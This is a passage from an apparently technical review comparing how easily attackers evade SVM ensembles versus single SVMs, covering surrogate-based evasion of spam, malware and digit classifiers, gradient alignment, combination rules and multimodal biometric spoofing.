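The abstract of the 2018 study claims only that ensembles are "not necessarily more robust" than a single classifier, and the experiments support that. The conclusion claims that ensembles are more susceptible to attackers with limited knowledge. This is too broad, because an attacker with half of the training emails also has limited knowledge, and the email ensembles were harder for that attacker to evade than a single classifier.

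Both datasets were small even by the standards of 2018. The 2010 study trained on 20,000 emails, and this one on 1,377. An attacker with 10% of the PDF training data had to estimate the weights of 114 keywords from about 33 files. The study does not show whether more training data and more features would make the single SVM easier or harder to estimate.

The attacker's data were also unusually similar to the target's training data, since both came from the same email collection or the same set of PDF files. A spammer who collects emails elsewhere would get different topics and senders, and perhaps another language. This might shrink or increase the ensembles' disadvantage.

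The attacker apparently always used a surrogate of the same type as the target, so attacks on a single SVM relied on a single-SVM surrogate. In their 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues had suggested that attackers could estimate the target better by averaging several classifiers trained with bagging or the random subspace method. If that works against a single SVM, some of the single SVM's apparent advantage over ensembles comes from the attacker's poor choice of surrogate.

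The study does not mention setting the classifiers to the same false alarm rate, and a different threshold could move the crossover point. This matters less for the finding that worse data hurt the attacker more against a single SVM, because that finding compares each target with itself.

The attack on voting ensembles was only approximate, because the attacker followed the mean of the members' gradients. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, a 2020 paper on image classifiers, describes this kind of approximation as the only method then in use against voting ensembles. One drawback, explained in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019), is that members the attacker has already fooled still contribute to the mean and can steer the search away from the others. A better attack could only make the voting ensembles look easier to evade. The approximation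 therefore cannot explain why voting ensembles did worse than single SVMs when the attacker had little data, but it may exaggerate their advantage when the attacker had more.

The RBF results have a similar weakness because the published procedure ranks the features only once, at the original input, even though an RBF SVM's gradient changes with the input. The attack may therefore change more features than necessary against both single SVMs and ensembles, and the hardness figures for RBF kernels are not true minimums.

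### Later tests

The 2024 paper again found that email ensembles were easier to evade than single SVMs when the attacker had only similar data. The gap remained small on the PDF files. For the digits, the researchers trained each target on 500 images, gave the attacker another 500, and counted how many pixels the attacker had to change in 100 images of a 6. Single SVMs and ordinary ensembles were about equally hard to evade. These results make a programming error or a lucky run less likely, but they come from the same lead author and, apart from the digits, the same data. No independent group seems to have repeated the central comparison between SVM ensembles and single SVMs attacked using surrogates trained on different amounts of data.

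More recent studies test other attackers or ensembles. In June 2026, Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues found an ensemble harder to evade than a single SVM for an attacker who did not know the model. The attacker submitted inputs, saw only their labels, and searched in different directions for the nearest input that the classifier would accept, without training a surrogate. This attack always succeeded against the single SVM. Against a version of the ensemble that did not pick members at random, it succeeded 36% of the time and needed more queries than against the single SVM in about two thirds of cases.

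That is a large difference, but the test used only 600 artificial examples with ten features. The ensemble's members also learned from selected features and from training data with added noise, so the result does not show how much of the difference came from combining classifiers. The result is compatible with the 2018 finding because an attacker who searches by trial and error does not benefit when the target's weights are easy to estimate from data.

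Two other recent studies give little evidence that combining classifiers protects them. *RobEns*, a study of attacks on detectors for network traffic from connected devices, tested a voting ensemble that included an SVM. Black-box attacks succeeded against the ensemble 46% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the dataset, about as often as against several of its members. *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations* (Irawan and Atmajaya, 2026) combined two linear malware detectors that were not SVMs and found only a marginal improvement against an attacker with full knowledge.

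Ensembles are not always easier to copy than single classifiers. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested attackers who sent between 1,000 and 10,000 queries to a classifier and trained a copy on its answers. Linear models, including a single linear SVM, were easier to copy than a random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees. The best copies of the linear models gave the same answer as the original on about 96% of inputs. A random forest combines many branching rules, but the average of 100 linear SVMs is still one linear classifier, so results for one kind of ensemble may not hold for the other.

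## Why is an ensemble easier to copy than a single machine?

Averaging cancels part of the random variation in the members' weights. Two SVMs trained on different collections of email will give many words different weights, partly because each fits chance patterns in its own collection. The weights of two ensembles trained on those same collections differ less. An attacker's ensemble is therefore a closer copy of a target ensemble than an attacker's single SVM is of a target SVM.

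Zhang and colleagues expected their 2018 result for this reason, but they did not measure how much the weights varied. The best evidence comes from a study of why attacks transfer, but that study did not test SVM ensembles.

### How gradient alignment affects an attack

Demontis and colleagues measure the success of a transferred attack by the target's loss on the modified input, meaning how wrong the target is about it. For evasion they use the loss ℓ(x) = −y·g(x). A malicious input has y = +1, so its loss is its score with the sign reversed, and raising the loss lowers the score. If the attacker changes the input by δ, then

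ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x).

This is exact for a linear SVM and approximate for an RBF SVM, where it works best when the changes are small or the score curves gently.

An attacker without the target's gradient follows the surrogate's gradient, ∇ℓ̂, instead. If the change can have a Euclidean length of at most ε, the best choice is δ = ε∇ℓ̂/‖∇ℓ̂‖. Putting this into the formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

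Δℓ ≈ ε · S · R, where S = ‖∇ℓ‖ and R = (∇ℓ̂·∇ℓ) / (‖∇ℓ̂‖ ‖∇ℓ‖).

S is the size of the target's gradient. R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the target's gradient and the surrogate's. An attacker with full knowledge of the target has an R of 1, so R is the fraction of that attacker's damage that can be achieved with the surrogate. Against a linear target, an attacker using the surrogate has to change the input 1/R times as much to do the same damage.

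Suppose a crude surrogate for the toy filter with weights (4, 1, 1, 1, 1) gives all five words the same weight. The alignment is 8/(√20 · √5) = 0.8, so the attacker has to go 1.25 times as far as with the true weights. This assumes that features can change by any amount, which is true of pixels but not of words. When the attacker can only switch features on or off, the ratio C(k) from the gradient correlation replaces R. Unlike the gradient correlation, alignment falls when the surrogate gets a sign wrong.

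Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given input when the training set changes:

V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])².

If the variance V is large, an attack on a curved surrogate may end at a point that looks good only because of the particular examples in the attacker's training set. A linear surrogate has no such points, but variance still matters because weights that change a lot from one training set to the next tend to align badly with the target's.

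S and V can be compared only between classifiers trained with the same algorithm. Multiplying an SVM's weights and constant by ten makes its gradient ten times as large without moving its boundary. In the experiments, a weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest classifier to evade.

### Weakly and strongly regularized SVMs

Demontis and colleagues trained each kind of classifier with weak and with strong regularization. For linear SVMs, they set C to 100 for weak regularization and 0.01 for strong. The larger C leaves more noise in the weights.

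One task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s in images of 784 pixels. The researchers trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on another 5,900, then used the attack to modify 1,000 test images. They repeated this ten times. The table shows the results for the linear SVMs when the attacker could change each image by a Euclidean distance of 2, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Target SVM | Surrogate SVM | Alignment | Images misclassified |
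|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly regularized | none (full knowledge) | 1 | 100% |
| Weakly regularized | weakly regularized | 0.14 | 27% |
| Weakly regularized | strongly regularized | 0.32 | 80% |
| Strongly regularized | none (full knowledge) | 1 | 79% |
| Strongly regularized | weakly regularized | 0.35 | 11% |
| Strongly regularized | strongly regularized | 0.88 | 70% |

The strongly regularized SVM was harder to evade when the attacker had full knowledge of the target. But it was easier to evade when the attacker used a surrogate of the same kind as the target. The attack then worked on 70% of images, compared with 27% against the other SVM. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on email, with an ensemble in place of the strongly regularized SVM.

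The reversal was smaller for RBF SVMs. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded on 81% of images against the weakly regularized SVM and 66% against the strongly regularized one. An attacker using surrogates of the same kind succeeded on 48% and 53%, respectively.

An attack's success depends on the size of the target's gradients as well as on alignment. In the table, the weakly regularized target has an error rate of 80% at an alignment of 0.32, while the other target has an error rate of 11% at 0.35. The weakly regularized target has much larger gradients, so each step in a roughly right direction changes its score more. In a conference talk, Demontis and colleagues gave the example of two RBF SVMs with gradient sizes of 0.16 under weak regularization and 0.08 under strong regularization. Alignment was still a good predictor of how much less effective an attack became when transferred.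 Across pairs of surrogates and targets, its correlation with the ratio of limited-knowledge to white-box error was 0.91 on the digits and 0.69 on Android malware.

The Android experiment used DREBIN, a collection of about 120,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious apps. The researchers kept 5,000 features, set the detectors to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless apps, and let the attacker add features but not remove them. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and added five features, 98% of the malware evaded the weakly regularized linear SVM but only 27% evaded the strongly regularized one. Alignment between SVMs of the same kind was again lower with weak regularization (0.22) than with strong regularization (0.64).

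This time, however, the better alignment usually did not reverse the order. With ten added features and surrogates of the same kind, 83% of the malware evaded the weakly regularized SVM and 38% evaded the strongly regularized one. The order reversed only when the attacker could add 30 features and had a fifth of the surrogate data, and the difference was small, with 83% evading the weakly regularized SVM and 88% the strongly regularized one. With all the surrogate data, the weakly regularized SVM was again easier to evade, at 96% compared with 90%.

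### A simple model of noisy weights

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how the same thing could happen with an ensemble. It is not fitted to the email experiments.

Suppose that every linear SVM trained for a task has weights w = s + n. The part s is common to all of them, and n is noise that depends on the training examples. Let v be the noise-to-signal ratio, the average of ‖n‖² divided by ‖s‖². With many features, independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to s. The product of two machines' weight vectors is then about ‖s‖², while each vector has a squared length of about ‖s‖²(1 + v). So two independent machines have an alignment of

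R = 1/(1 + v).

Now average M members whose noise has a correlation of ρ between any two of them. The noise-to-signal ratio of the ensemble is

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

The members learn from the same emails, so their noise is correlated, and adding members can remove only the part of the noise that differs between them. *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation* (2026) proves a corresponding limit for bagging in a different estimation problem, where the variance of the average cannot fall below the covariance between the individual estimates. Variation caused by random features does average out. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) finds, for a related kind of regression, that averaging over E random sets of features divides the variance they cause by E.

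Let v = 1, ρ = 0.2 and M = 100. Two single machines then have an alignment of 0.50. The ensemble's noise-to-signal ratio is 0.208, so two ensembles have an alignment of 1/1.208, or 0.83. Most of the improvement comes from the first ten members, which alone would give 0.78.

Set the white-box cost of evading the single machine to 1 and suppose that the ensemble costs 1.3. That is close to the email result in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection*, where the linear ensemble took 28% more changes. Dividing by the alignment gives the cost for an attacker who trains a surrogate of the same kind on independent data:

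- single machine: 1/0.50 = 2.0
- ensemble: 1.3/0.83 = 1.57

The ensemble is harder to evade than the single machine for an attacker who knows its weights, but easier for one who has to estimate them.

The factor of 1.3 needs no separate assumption, because the noise alone produces almost the same figure. Noise makes the weight vector longer, but on average it adds nothing to the score of a new email. A noisy machine therefore has a larger gradient for the same score, which makes it easier to evade for an attacker who knows that gradient. With the numbers above, such an attacker would have to change an email √(2/1.208), or 1.29, times as much to evade the ensemble as to evade the single machine. The same noise in the single machine also misleads an attacker who has only a poor copy of it.

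### Why more shared data restores the order

So far the attacker's data have been independent of the target's. An attacker who gets some of the target's training emails can also learn some of the target's noise. This helps much more against the single machine, which has more noise to learn.

Let c be the correlation between the noise that the target and the surrogate pick up from their training data. It is 0 for independent data and 1 for identical data. For simplicity, assume that the surrogate is as noisy as the target whatever the size of its training set. The alignment is then

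- single machine: (1 + cv)/(1 + v)
- ensemble: (1 + cρv)/(1 + ρv + (1 − ρ)v/M)

Here the correlated noise comes from the data. The rest of the noise comes from each member's random choice of features, which the attacker cannot learn from the emails.

| Correlation of the noise, c | Cost, single machine | Cost, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.57 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
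| 1 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

The ensemble and the single machine are equally hard to evade when c is about 0.37. In the email experiments the crossover came at about 30% of the training data, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because c is a correlation, not a share of the emails. The model does account for the direction of the change. It also fits the scenario in which the attacker had only similar emails, where c stays at 0 and so the ensemble is easier to evade throughout.

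The model fits the effect of more data less well. More independent data should make the surrogate itself less noisy, but in the email experiments, having more of the similar emails made little difference. On the digits, more data made one surrogate worse. When Demontis and colleagues attacked the weakly regularized linear SVM with a surrogate of the same kind, the attack worked on 52% of images if the surrogate had learned from a fifth of the data and on 27% if it had learned from all of it.

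A possible reason is that the SVM's training objective sums the margin violations over all examples. With five times as many examples and the same C, the violations count roughly five times as much relative to the penalty on large weights, so regularization is weaker. Zhang and colleagues also kept C fixed, so weaker regularization may have hidden some of the benefit of extra data in their experiments too. An attacker could avoid the problem by lowering C.

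### A better surrogate against the single machine

The comparison above is seriously flawed because it assumes that the attacker copies a single SVM with another single SVM. An ensemble surrogate, which Biggio and colleagues suggested in 2013, may do better.

If two machines have the same common part but noise-to-signal ratios of v₁ and v₂, their alignment is

R = 1/√((1 + v₁)(1 + v₂)).

This is 0.64 for a single target with a ratio of 1 and an ensemble surrogate with a ratio of 0.208. The effort needed to evade the single machine falls from 2.0 to 1.55, about the same as the 1.57 for the ensemble, so the single machine loses its advantage.

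This would happen with other numbers too. The surrogate's weights are unrelated to the target's noise when the training data are independent, so following them lowers the target's score only through the common part. The target's noise neither helps nor hinders the attacker on average. In the model, the cost of evasion then depends only on how noisy the surrogate is. (The small gap between 1.55 and 1.57 comes from rounding the white-box cost to 1.3.)

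The digit experiment supports the objection. Switching to a strongly regularized surrogate raised the attack's success against the weakly regularized SVM from 27% to 80%. The attack's success against the strongly regularized SVM was 70%, so the weakly regularized one was again easier to evade, as it was when the attacker had full knowledge.

The measured alignments also agree well with the formula, considering how crude the model is. The formula gives the alignment between two different kinds of machine as the geometric mean of the alignments within each kind. For the linear SVMs on digits, this is √(0.14 × 0.88) = 0.35, and the measured values were 0.32 and 0.35, depending on which kind was the surrogate. For the RBF SVMs, the formula gives 0.76, and both measured values were 0.75.

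The formula fails on the Android data, where it gives 0.38 for the linear SVMs but the measured alignments were only 0.13 and 0.17. The SVMs with weak and strong regularization must have differed systematically, perhaps in which features they relied on, as well as through random noise. The choice of surrogate was also less clear-cut, so an attacker would benefit from trying both kinds. With ten added features, 83% of the malware got past the weakly regularized target when the surrogate was also weakly regularized, compared with 65% when the surrogate was strongly regularized.

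Research on neural networks gives a more general reason to expect ensemble surrogates to work. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat the attacker's classifiers as a sample from all the classifiers the target might be. They define transferability error as how much worse an attack planned on the sample does, on average across all those classifiers, than the best possible attack. One term in their upper bound on this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of surrogates. Their theory and their experiments with 54 models favour using more surrogates, with more variety among them, and simpler surrogates if they overfit.

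A single surrogate with strong regularization may be nearly as good. Demontis and colleagues write that strong regularization has a similar effect to averaging the gradients of several classifiers, and it takes less computation.

The 2018 results therefore show only that single SVMs were harder to evade for attackers who copied the target's design, not for all attackers with limited data. The objection does not support the old belief in ensembles either, because although it removes the single machine's advantage in the model, the ensemble keeps almost none of the extra protection it had against a fully informed attacker.

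### Ensembling or low variance?

If low variance makes a classifier easy to copy, other ways of lowering variance should have the same effect as an ensemble. The digit experiment suggests this, since the same reversal occurred with single SVMs that had different values of C.

Averaging is also mathematically connected to regularization. In *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles*, LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2019) studied an ensemble much like the random subspace method. Each member uses least squares, which minimizes the squared errors, to learn to predict a number from a random subset of the features and examples. The members have no regularization. Ridge regression, by comparison, is a single least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights like the one in an SVM. They proved that a large ensemble with the best subset size has the same expected error as ridge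 regression with the best penalty.

For example, suppose there are twice as many examples as features and the noise in the outcomes is as strong as the signal. One least-squares fit to all the data then has an expected error of 1, no better than always predicting zero. According to their formula, a large ensemble whose members each use about 59% of the features has an error of 0.41, the same as the best ridge regression. The random choice of examples has no effect in the limit, provided each member has more examples than features.

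The theorem assumes independent, normally distributed features and very large datasets. The expected error then equals the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones, so the result is about how accurately both methods recover the weights, which is what matters to someone building a surrogate.

Later work extends the connection. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* shows that, with enough random sets of features, the average becomes ridge regression with a different penalty. *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) notes that researchers have also connected ridge regression to training on noisy data and to stopping training early. Training on noisy data or stopping early might therefore also make a classifier easier to copy, though this is a guess.

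None of this proves that an SVM ensemble is equivalent to one well-regularized SVM, because SVMs do not minimize squared error. *Fluctuations, Bias, Variance & Ensemble of Learners* (Loureiro et al., 2022) gives a more general theory for ensembles of linear models trained on different but correlated features, with any convex loss, including the SVM's. One could use it to calculate v and ρ instead of inventing their values, but it covers prediction error, not evasion.

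How much averaging changes an SVM depends on how noisy the SVM was. Valentini and Dietterich (2004), in *Bias-Variance Analysis of Support Vector Machines*, split SVM error into bias (systematic error) and variance for several types of kernel. In a talk on their earlier paper, *Low Bias Bagged Support Vector Machines* (2003), they recommended tuning each member of a bagged ensemble for the lowest bias. This usually means accepting more variance in the members, which averaging then reduces. An ensemble built this way would probably be much easier to copy than any of its members. Averaging strongly regularized SVMs should make less difference.

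Combining classifiers does not always produce a smooth score. The decision trees in a random forest can change their output abruptly when a feature crosses a threshold. On the digits, Demontis and colleagues found that random forests misclassified roughly half the images after a change of only 1, whichever surrogate the attacker used. One tree classified an image as an "8" if a single pixel exceeded 0.002. On the Android data, the attack added at most 30 features, which left most trees unaffected, and no more than about 15% of the malware evaded the forests.

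A direct test for SVMs would compare an ensemble with a single SVM regularized until its weights vary as little between training sets as the ensemble's do. If the two were equally easy to copy, low variance would be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues used C = 1 for all their linear SVMs, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of low variance from any other effect of using an ensemble.

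Making the weights noisier is a poor defense because it helps only while attackers use equally noisy surrogates, and it makes the classifier easier to evade if its weights leak. Demontis and colleagues recommend simpler, more strongly regularized classifiers despite their better alignment, because their smaller gradients limit the damage any attack can do.

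## When does one change to an input evade most members at once?

Both members of the toy filter give their largest weight to the first word of the toy email, so deleting that word lowers both scores, one from 4 to −1 and the other from 6 to 3. This single deletion evades the first member and takes the attacker about halfway to evading the second. How much work an ensemble adds for the attacker depends on how often one change lowers several members' scores, and on how many members the combination rule forces the attacker to evade.

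### Why members share weaknesses

Bagged members and random subspace members are trained on much the same emails, with features from the same vocabulary and the same objective. Nearly every member that has a decisive word among its features will therefore give it a large weight.

Some overlap is unavoidable. Let μ₊ be the average feature vector of malicious inputs and μ₋ that of legitimate ones. Moving an input by t(μ₋ − μ₊) changes the score of linear member m by

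−t wᵐ·(μ₊ − μ₋).

The product wᵐ·(μ₊ − μ₋) is the gap between the member's average score for malicious inputs and its average score for legitimate ones. A member without such a gap would be close to useless. Moving an input in the direction μ₋ − μ₊ therefore lowers the score of every useful member, however it was trained. For spam, this roughly means removing typical spam words and adding typical honest ones. It may not be the fastest way to evade some members, but it brings the attacker closer to evading all of them.

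Research on neural networks has found much more overlap than this minimum. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that the changes that fool a model span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two separately trained models share a significant part of it. The models' boundaries were also close together in arbitrary directions. However, the researchers constructed cases in which attacks do not transfer, so an attack planned on one model may not work on another.

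Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models share weaknesses because they learn the same informative but easily altered patterns from the same data. They altered images until a classifier assigned them to the wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained new classifiers on them. The new classifiers did fairly well on ordinary images, so the alterations must have contained real evidence about the classes. For spam filters, an equivalent pattern is a word that is good evidence of spam but easy to misspell.

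### How many members a few changes reach

The random subspace method limits the overlap, since a member can't react to a feature that it never uses. If each member uses a random share p of the features, k changes reach on average a fraction

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

of the members. An attacker with full knowledge needed about five changes to evade the linear email ensemble in the 2024 experiments, so k = 5 is a realistic number.

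| Share of features per member | Members reached by one change | Members reached by five changes | Changes seen by the average member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.5 |

When each member is trained on a random half of the features, as in the email experiments, almost every member uses at least one of the features the attacker changes. When each member is trained on only a tenth, most members use none of them. Under majority voting, the attacker would then need to change about seven features just to affect the inputs of half the members.

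A change can reach a member without being enough to evade it. When members use half of the features, about 19% of them use at most one of the five that the attacker changed. However, a member with few features relies more on each one, so each change that reaches it has a larger effect on its output. The formula also assumes that the attacker picks features without regard to which members use them, but an attacker who knows the ensemble can pick features that most members use.

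If the members share no features, changing one feature can affect only one member. An attacker must then change at least six features to evade a majority of eleven members. The drawback is that each member classifies inputs using only an eleventh of the features.

### Two members at an angle

Counting features ignores how much weight the members give them. The angle between two linear members' weight vectors takes this into account.

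Suppose that both weight vectors, u₁ and u₂, have length 1 and that the input lies at distance 1 from each member's boundary. If the attacker changes the input by δ, the members' scores are 1 + u₁·δ and 1 + u₂·δ. Their average is

1 + ½(u₁ + u₂)·δ.

If θ is the angle between u₁ and u₂, the vector ½(u₁ + u₂) has length cos(θ/2). The shortest change that brings the average down to zero therefore has length

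1 / cos(θ/2).

| Angle between the members | Cost of evading the average |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 60° | 1.15 |
| 90° | 1.41 |
| 120° | 2 |
| 150° | 3.86 |

The smallest change that evades the average runs midway between the two members' own directions and ends where their boundaries cross. In this symmetrical case, that change also evades both members.

The large gains from averaging require wide angles between the members' gradients, which are hard to get from accurate members trained for the same task. The gradient alignments that Demontis and colleagues measured between separately trained digit SVMs correspond to angles of about 82° with weak regularization and 28° with strong. Averaging two of the weakly regularized machines would increase the change needed to evade them by about 32%, while averaging two of the strongly regularized ones would increase it by only 3%. The angles would probably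 be even smaller between members that share training data.

Adding more members helps up to a limit. If M members all lie at distance 1 and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is r, the cost is

1 / √(r + (1 − r)/M).

When each pair of members' weight vectors is 60° apart (r = 0.5), the smallest change that evades all ten members of an ensemble is 1.35 times as large as the change needed to evade one. With a hundred members the ratio is 1.41, and adding more never raises it past 1.42. If the vectors are at right angles, the ratio grows without limit as √M, where M is the number of members.

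The analysis so far measures effort by Euclidean distance, which suits pixels better than words. If two members use separate words and each takes three deletions to evade, evading both takes six. That is twice as many deletions, but the Euclidean distance rises by only 41% because the weight vectors are at a right angle.

### Never easier than the weakest member

The averages above were never easier to evade than a member. This holds in general for an attacker with full knowledge of the ensemble, and the proof is short.

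Let x be an input that every member flags, and let x' be any input with an average score below zero. An average can be negative only if at least one score is negative, so at least one member gives x' a negative score and accepts it. The distance from x to x' is therefore at least the smallest distance needed to evade that member, and so at least the smallest distance needed to evade the weakest member at x.

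The argument holds whether or not the members are linear, and for any measure of distance. For example, it holds for averaged RBF machines, when distance is the number of changed words, and when attackers can only add features. It also holds for majority voting, since evading a majority means evading at least one member. In the toy filter, evading one member takes one deletion, evading the other takes four, and evading their average takes three.

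The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If one member already lets the input through, the weakest member's distance is zero and the guarantee provides no information. It also concerns the shortest possible change, which an attacker with a surrogate rarely finds, so it doesn't conflict with the 2018 result that ensembles can be easier to evade with little data.

Someone deciding whether to replace a single SVM that uses all the features should compare the ensemble with that SVM, not with the ensemble's own members. Suppose each member keeps a random half of the single SVM's weights, and half of its constant. A typical member then gives an input half the single SVM's score, but its weight vector is 0.71 times as long, so its boundary is 0.71 times as far from the input. Averaging many such members produces half of every weight and half of the constant, which gives the same boundary as the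 single SVM. The ensemble is therefore 1.41 times as hard to evade as a typical member, but no harder than the single SVM.

In practice, each member learns its own weights, and members shift weight to features that the single SVM neglected. This can make their average harder to evade than the single SVM, or easier. On training data that a flat boundary can separate, an SVM that allows no violations picks the boundary farthest from the nearest example. An average of linear members also has a flat boundary, so its nearest training example can't be farther away than the SVM's.

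The weakest-member guarantee concerns the nearest example, of either class, in Euclidean distance. It allows the average number of changed features to be higher or lower for an ensemble than for a single SVM. Against a fully informed attacker, the linear ensembles in the 2024 paper did better than single SVMs on this average, while the RBF ensemble for digits did worse.

### Flagging on one vote or on agreement

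An ensemble of two can also combine its members' decisions instead of their scores. The OR rule flags an input if either member flags it, and the AND rule flags it only if both do. For two members whose boundaries are at a right angle, each at distance 1 from the input, the table gives the shortest change that evades each rule and the share of directions in the plane in which a change of length 1.5 succeeds.

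| Rule | Shortest change | Directions that work at length 1.5 | Shortest change at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 1 | 27% | 1.67 |
| AND | 1 | 52% | 2.72 |
| Averaging | 1.41 | 11% | 3.33 |
| OR | 1.41 | 2% | 2.02 |

Under the AND rule, an input evades the ensemble if it evades either member. The shortest change that works is no longer than for one member, but almost twice as many directions work, so the attack surface is larger. The extra directions matter most for an attacker with a poor surrogate, who is unlikely to find the shortest change but may still find another that works.

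The same smallest change evades both averaging and the OR rule here, but more directions of change evade averaging because a very low score from one member can outweigh the other member's flag. When the distances are unequal, the smallest changes differ too. If the members' boundaries lie at distances 1 and 2 from the input, a change of 2.12 evades the average, though the second member still flags the input. Evading both members, as the OR rule requires, takes a change of 2.24.

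The OR rule looks best so far, but it raises more false alarms. If two members each flag 1% of honest mail and their mistakes are independent, the OR rule flags 1.99% of it. With ten members it flags 9.6%. The AND rule with two members flags 0.01%. (If the members make the same mistakes, both rules stay close to 1%, but such members probably share weaknesses as well.)

The last column of the table therefore compares the rules at the same false alarm rate. Each member's scores for honest emails are assumed to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with no correlation between members, and the malicious email scores 4 on both. The designer sets the thresholds so that each rule flags 1% of honest emails. The OR rule needs a threshold of 2.57 for each member, while the AND rule needs only 1.28.

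With these numbers, the OR rule is the easiest of the three combinations to evade. It does better against more blatant spam. If the email scores 6 for both members, evading the OR rule takes a change of 4.84, compared with 4.72 for the AND rule and 6.16 for averaging. Averaging does well here because the two members are equally informative and make independent errors, which real members often don't.

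### The OR rule on real spam

Biggio and colleagues tested the OR rule in the 2009 paper that introduced the hardness of evasion. They split SpamAssassin's tests at random among linear SVMs and included its text classifier as one of the ensemble's members. They trained the SVMs on 10,000 of the TREC emails and evaluated the ensembles on 55,419 later ones. Each member's false alarm rate had to be below 1%. The hardness figures are for an attacker with full knowledge.

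| Classifier | False alarms | Missed spam | Hardness of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single SVM | 0.61% | 3.63% | 1.37 |
| OR of 3 members | 0.62% | 5.20% | 3.01 |
| OR of 10 members | 0.97% | 5.69% | 3.25 |

With three members, the attacker had to change more than twice as many features and false alarms barely rose, but the ensemble missed more spam before any attack. Going from three members to ten added little protection and noticeably increased false alarms.

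The OR rule did much better here than the normal model above would suggest, probably again because of the few very informative tests based on the text classifier. Switching off one or two of these tests was probably often enough to evade the single SVM. In the ensembles, an attacker who had dealt with the text classifier still had to deal with any other member that flagged the email. The paper did not test an average with evenly spread weights, which might have achieved the same result.

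The paper also contains a mathematical model in which all features are equally informative, but its conclusion there looks doubtful. The model has 300 independent features, each present in 25% of attacks and 15% of legitimate inputs. Biggio and colleagues report that OR ensembles of two to five members are harder to evade than one classifier. But with these numbers, and thresholds that minimize the sum of the two error rates, their formula for the hardness of evasion gives about 16 changes for the single classifier and about 12 for an ensemble of two. The experiment on real spam is better evidence for the OR rule.

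Some deployed systems use the rule anyway. Biggio and colleagues point out in their other 2009 study that the intrusion detection system Snort treats a network packet as an attack if the packet matches any of Snort's tests. This makes it easy to add a test whenever a new attack appears, and no later test can cancel an earlier one's alarm.

### Faking one trait out of two

An attacker can defeat a whole system by fooling one member. The clearest example is identity checks that combine several body traits, such as a face and a fingerprint. In *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju examined what happens when an impostor successfully fakes only one trait, whereas designers had assumed that an impostor would have to fake them all.

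Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, simulated a perfect copy by giving the attacked matcher scores drawn from those of genuine users, without making any fake fingers. They report that the share of impostors accepted rose dramatically under two widely used rules for combining scores. One is a weighted sum, and the other, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the scores are for a genuine user and for an impostor.

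In a follow-up, *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) found that faking either the face or the fingerprint was enough to fool the system. They also observed that a system with more sensors gives an impostor more points to attack.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each of two matchers gives impostors an average score of 0 and genuine users an average of 4, and that the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A system that adds the two scores and accepts 0.1% of ordinary impostors needs a threshold of about 4.4. An impostor with a perfect fake of one trait averages 4 in total and is accepted about 40% of the time.

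If the system instead rejects a person when any one matcher does (the OR rule applied to suspicion), the same impostor gets in only about 3% of the time. But the system also rejects about 3% of genuine users, compared with 0.5% when it adds the scores.

Real fakes are rarely perfect, so Akhtar and colleagues varied the strength of the simulated fake, using face and fingerprint scores from 517 people. They found that the likelihood ratio rule could be highly vulnerable even to weak fakes of one trait. When the score distributions are known exactly, no other rule makes fewer errors on honest users and ordinary impostors, but this guarantee does not cover someone with a fake finger.

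Later experiments used actual fakes. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) confirmed that attacking a single trait can work, but found that assuming a perfect copy can be too pessimistic. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) compared fake fingerprints made from materials such as silicone, gelatin and latex, and fake faces shown as photographs, prints and masks. The fakes always scored between impostors and genuine users, but how close they came to the genuine scores depended heavily on the technique used.

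*Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) found in simulations that combined systems were generally, though not always, more robust to fakes than single matchers. The comparison with spam is loose, because a face and a fingerprint have no features in common. An impostor can get in with one fake, even when the members share no weaknesses, because the combination rule lets a strong score make up for a weak one.

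### Planning one change against several members

An attacker who knows all the members can plan one change against them together, even if they use different features. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer trained five linear SVMs to tell apart handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s. Each SVM used only a random quarter of the pixels, so any two shared a quarter of their pixels on average. Perdomo and Singer then attacked 100 images that all five SVMs had classified correctly, using changes of Euclidean length 1.3.

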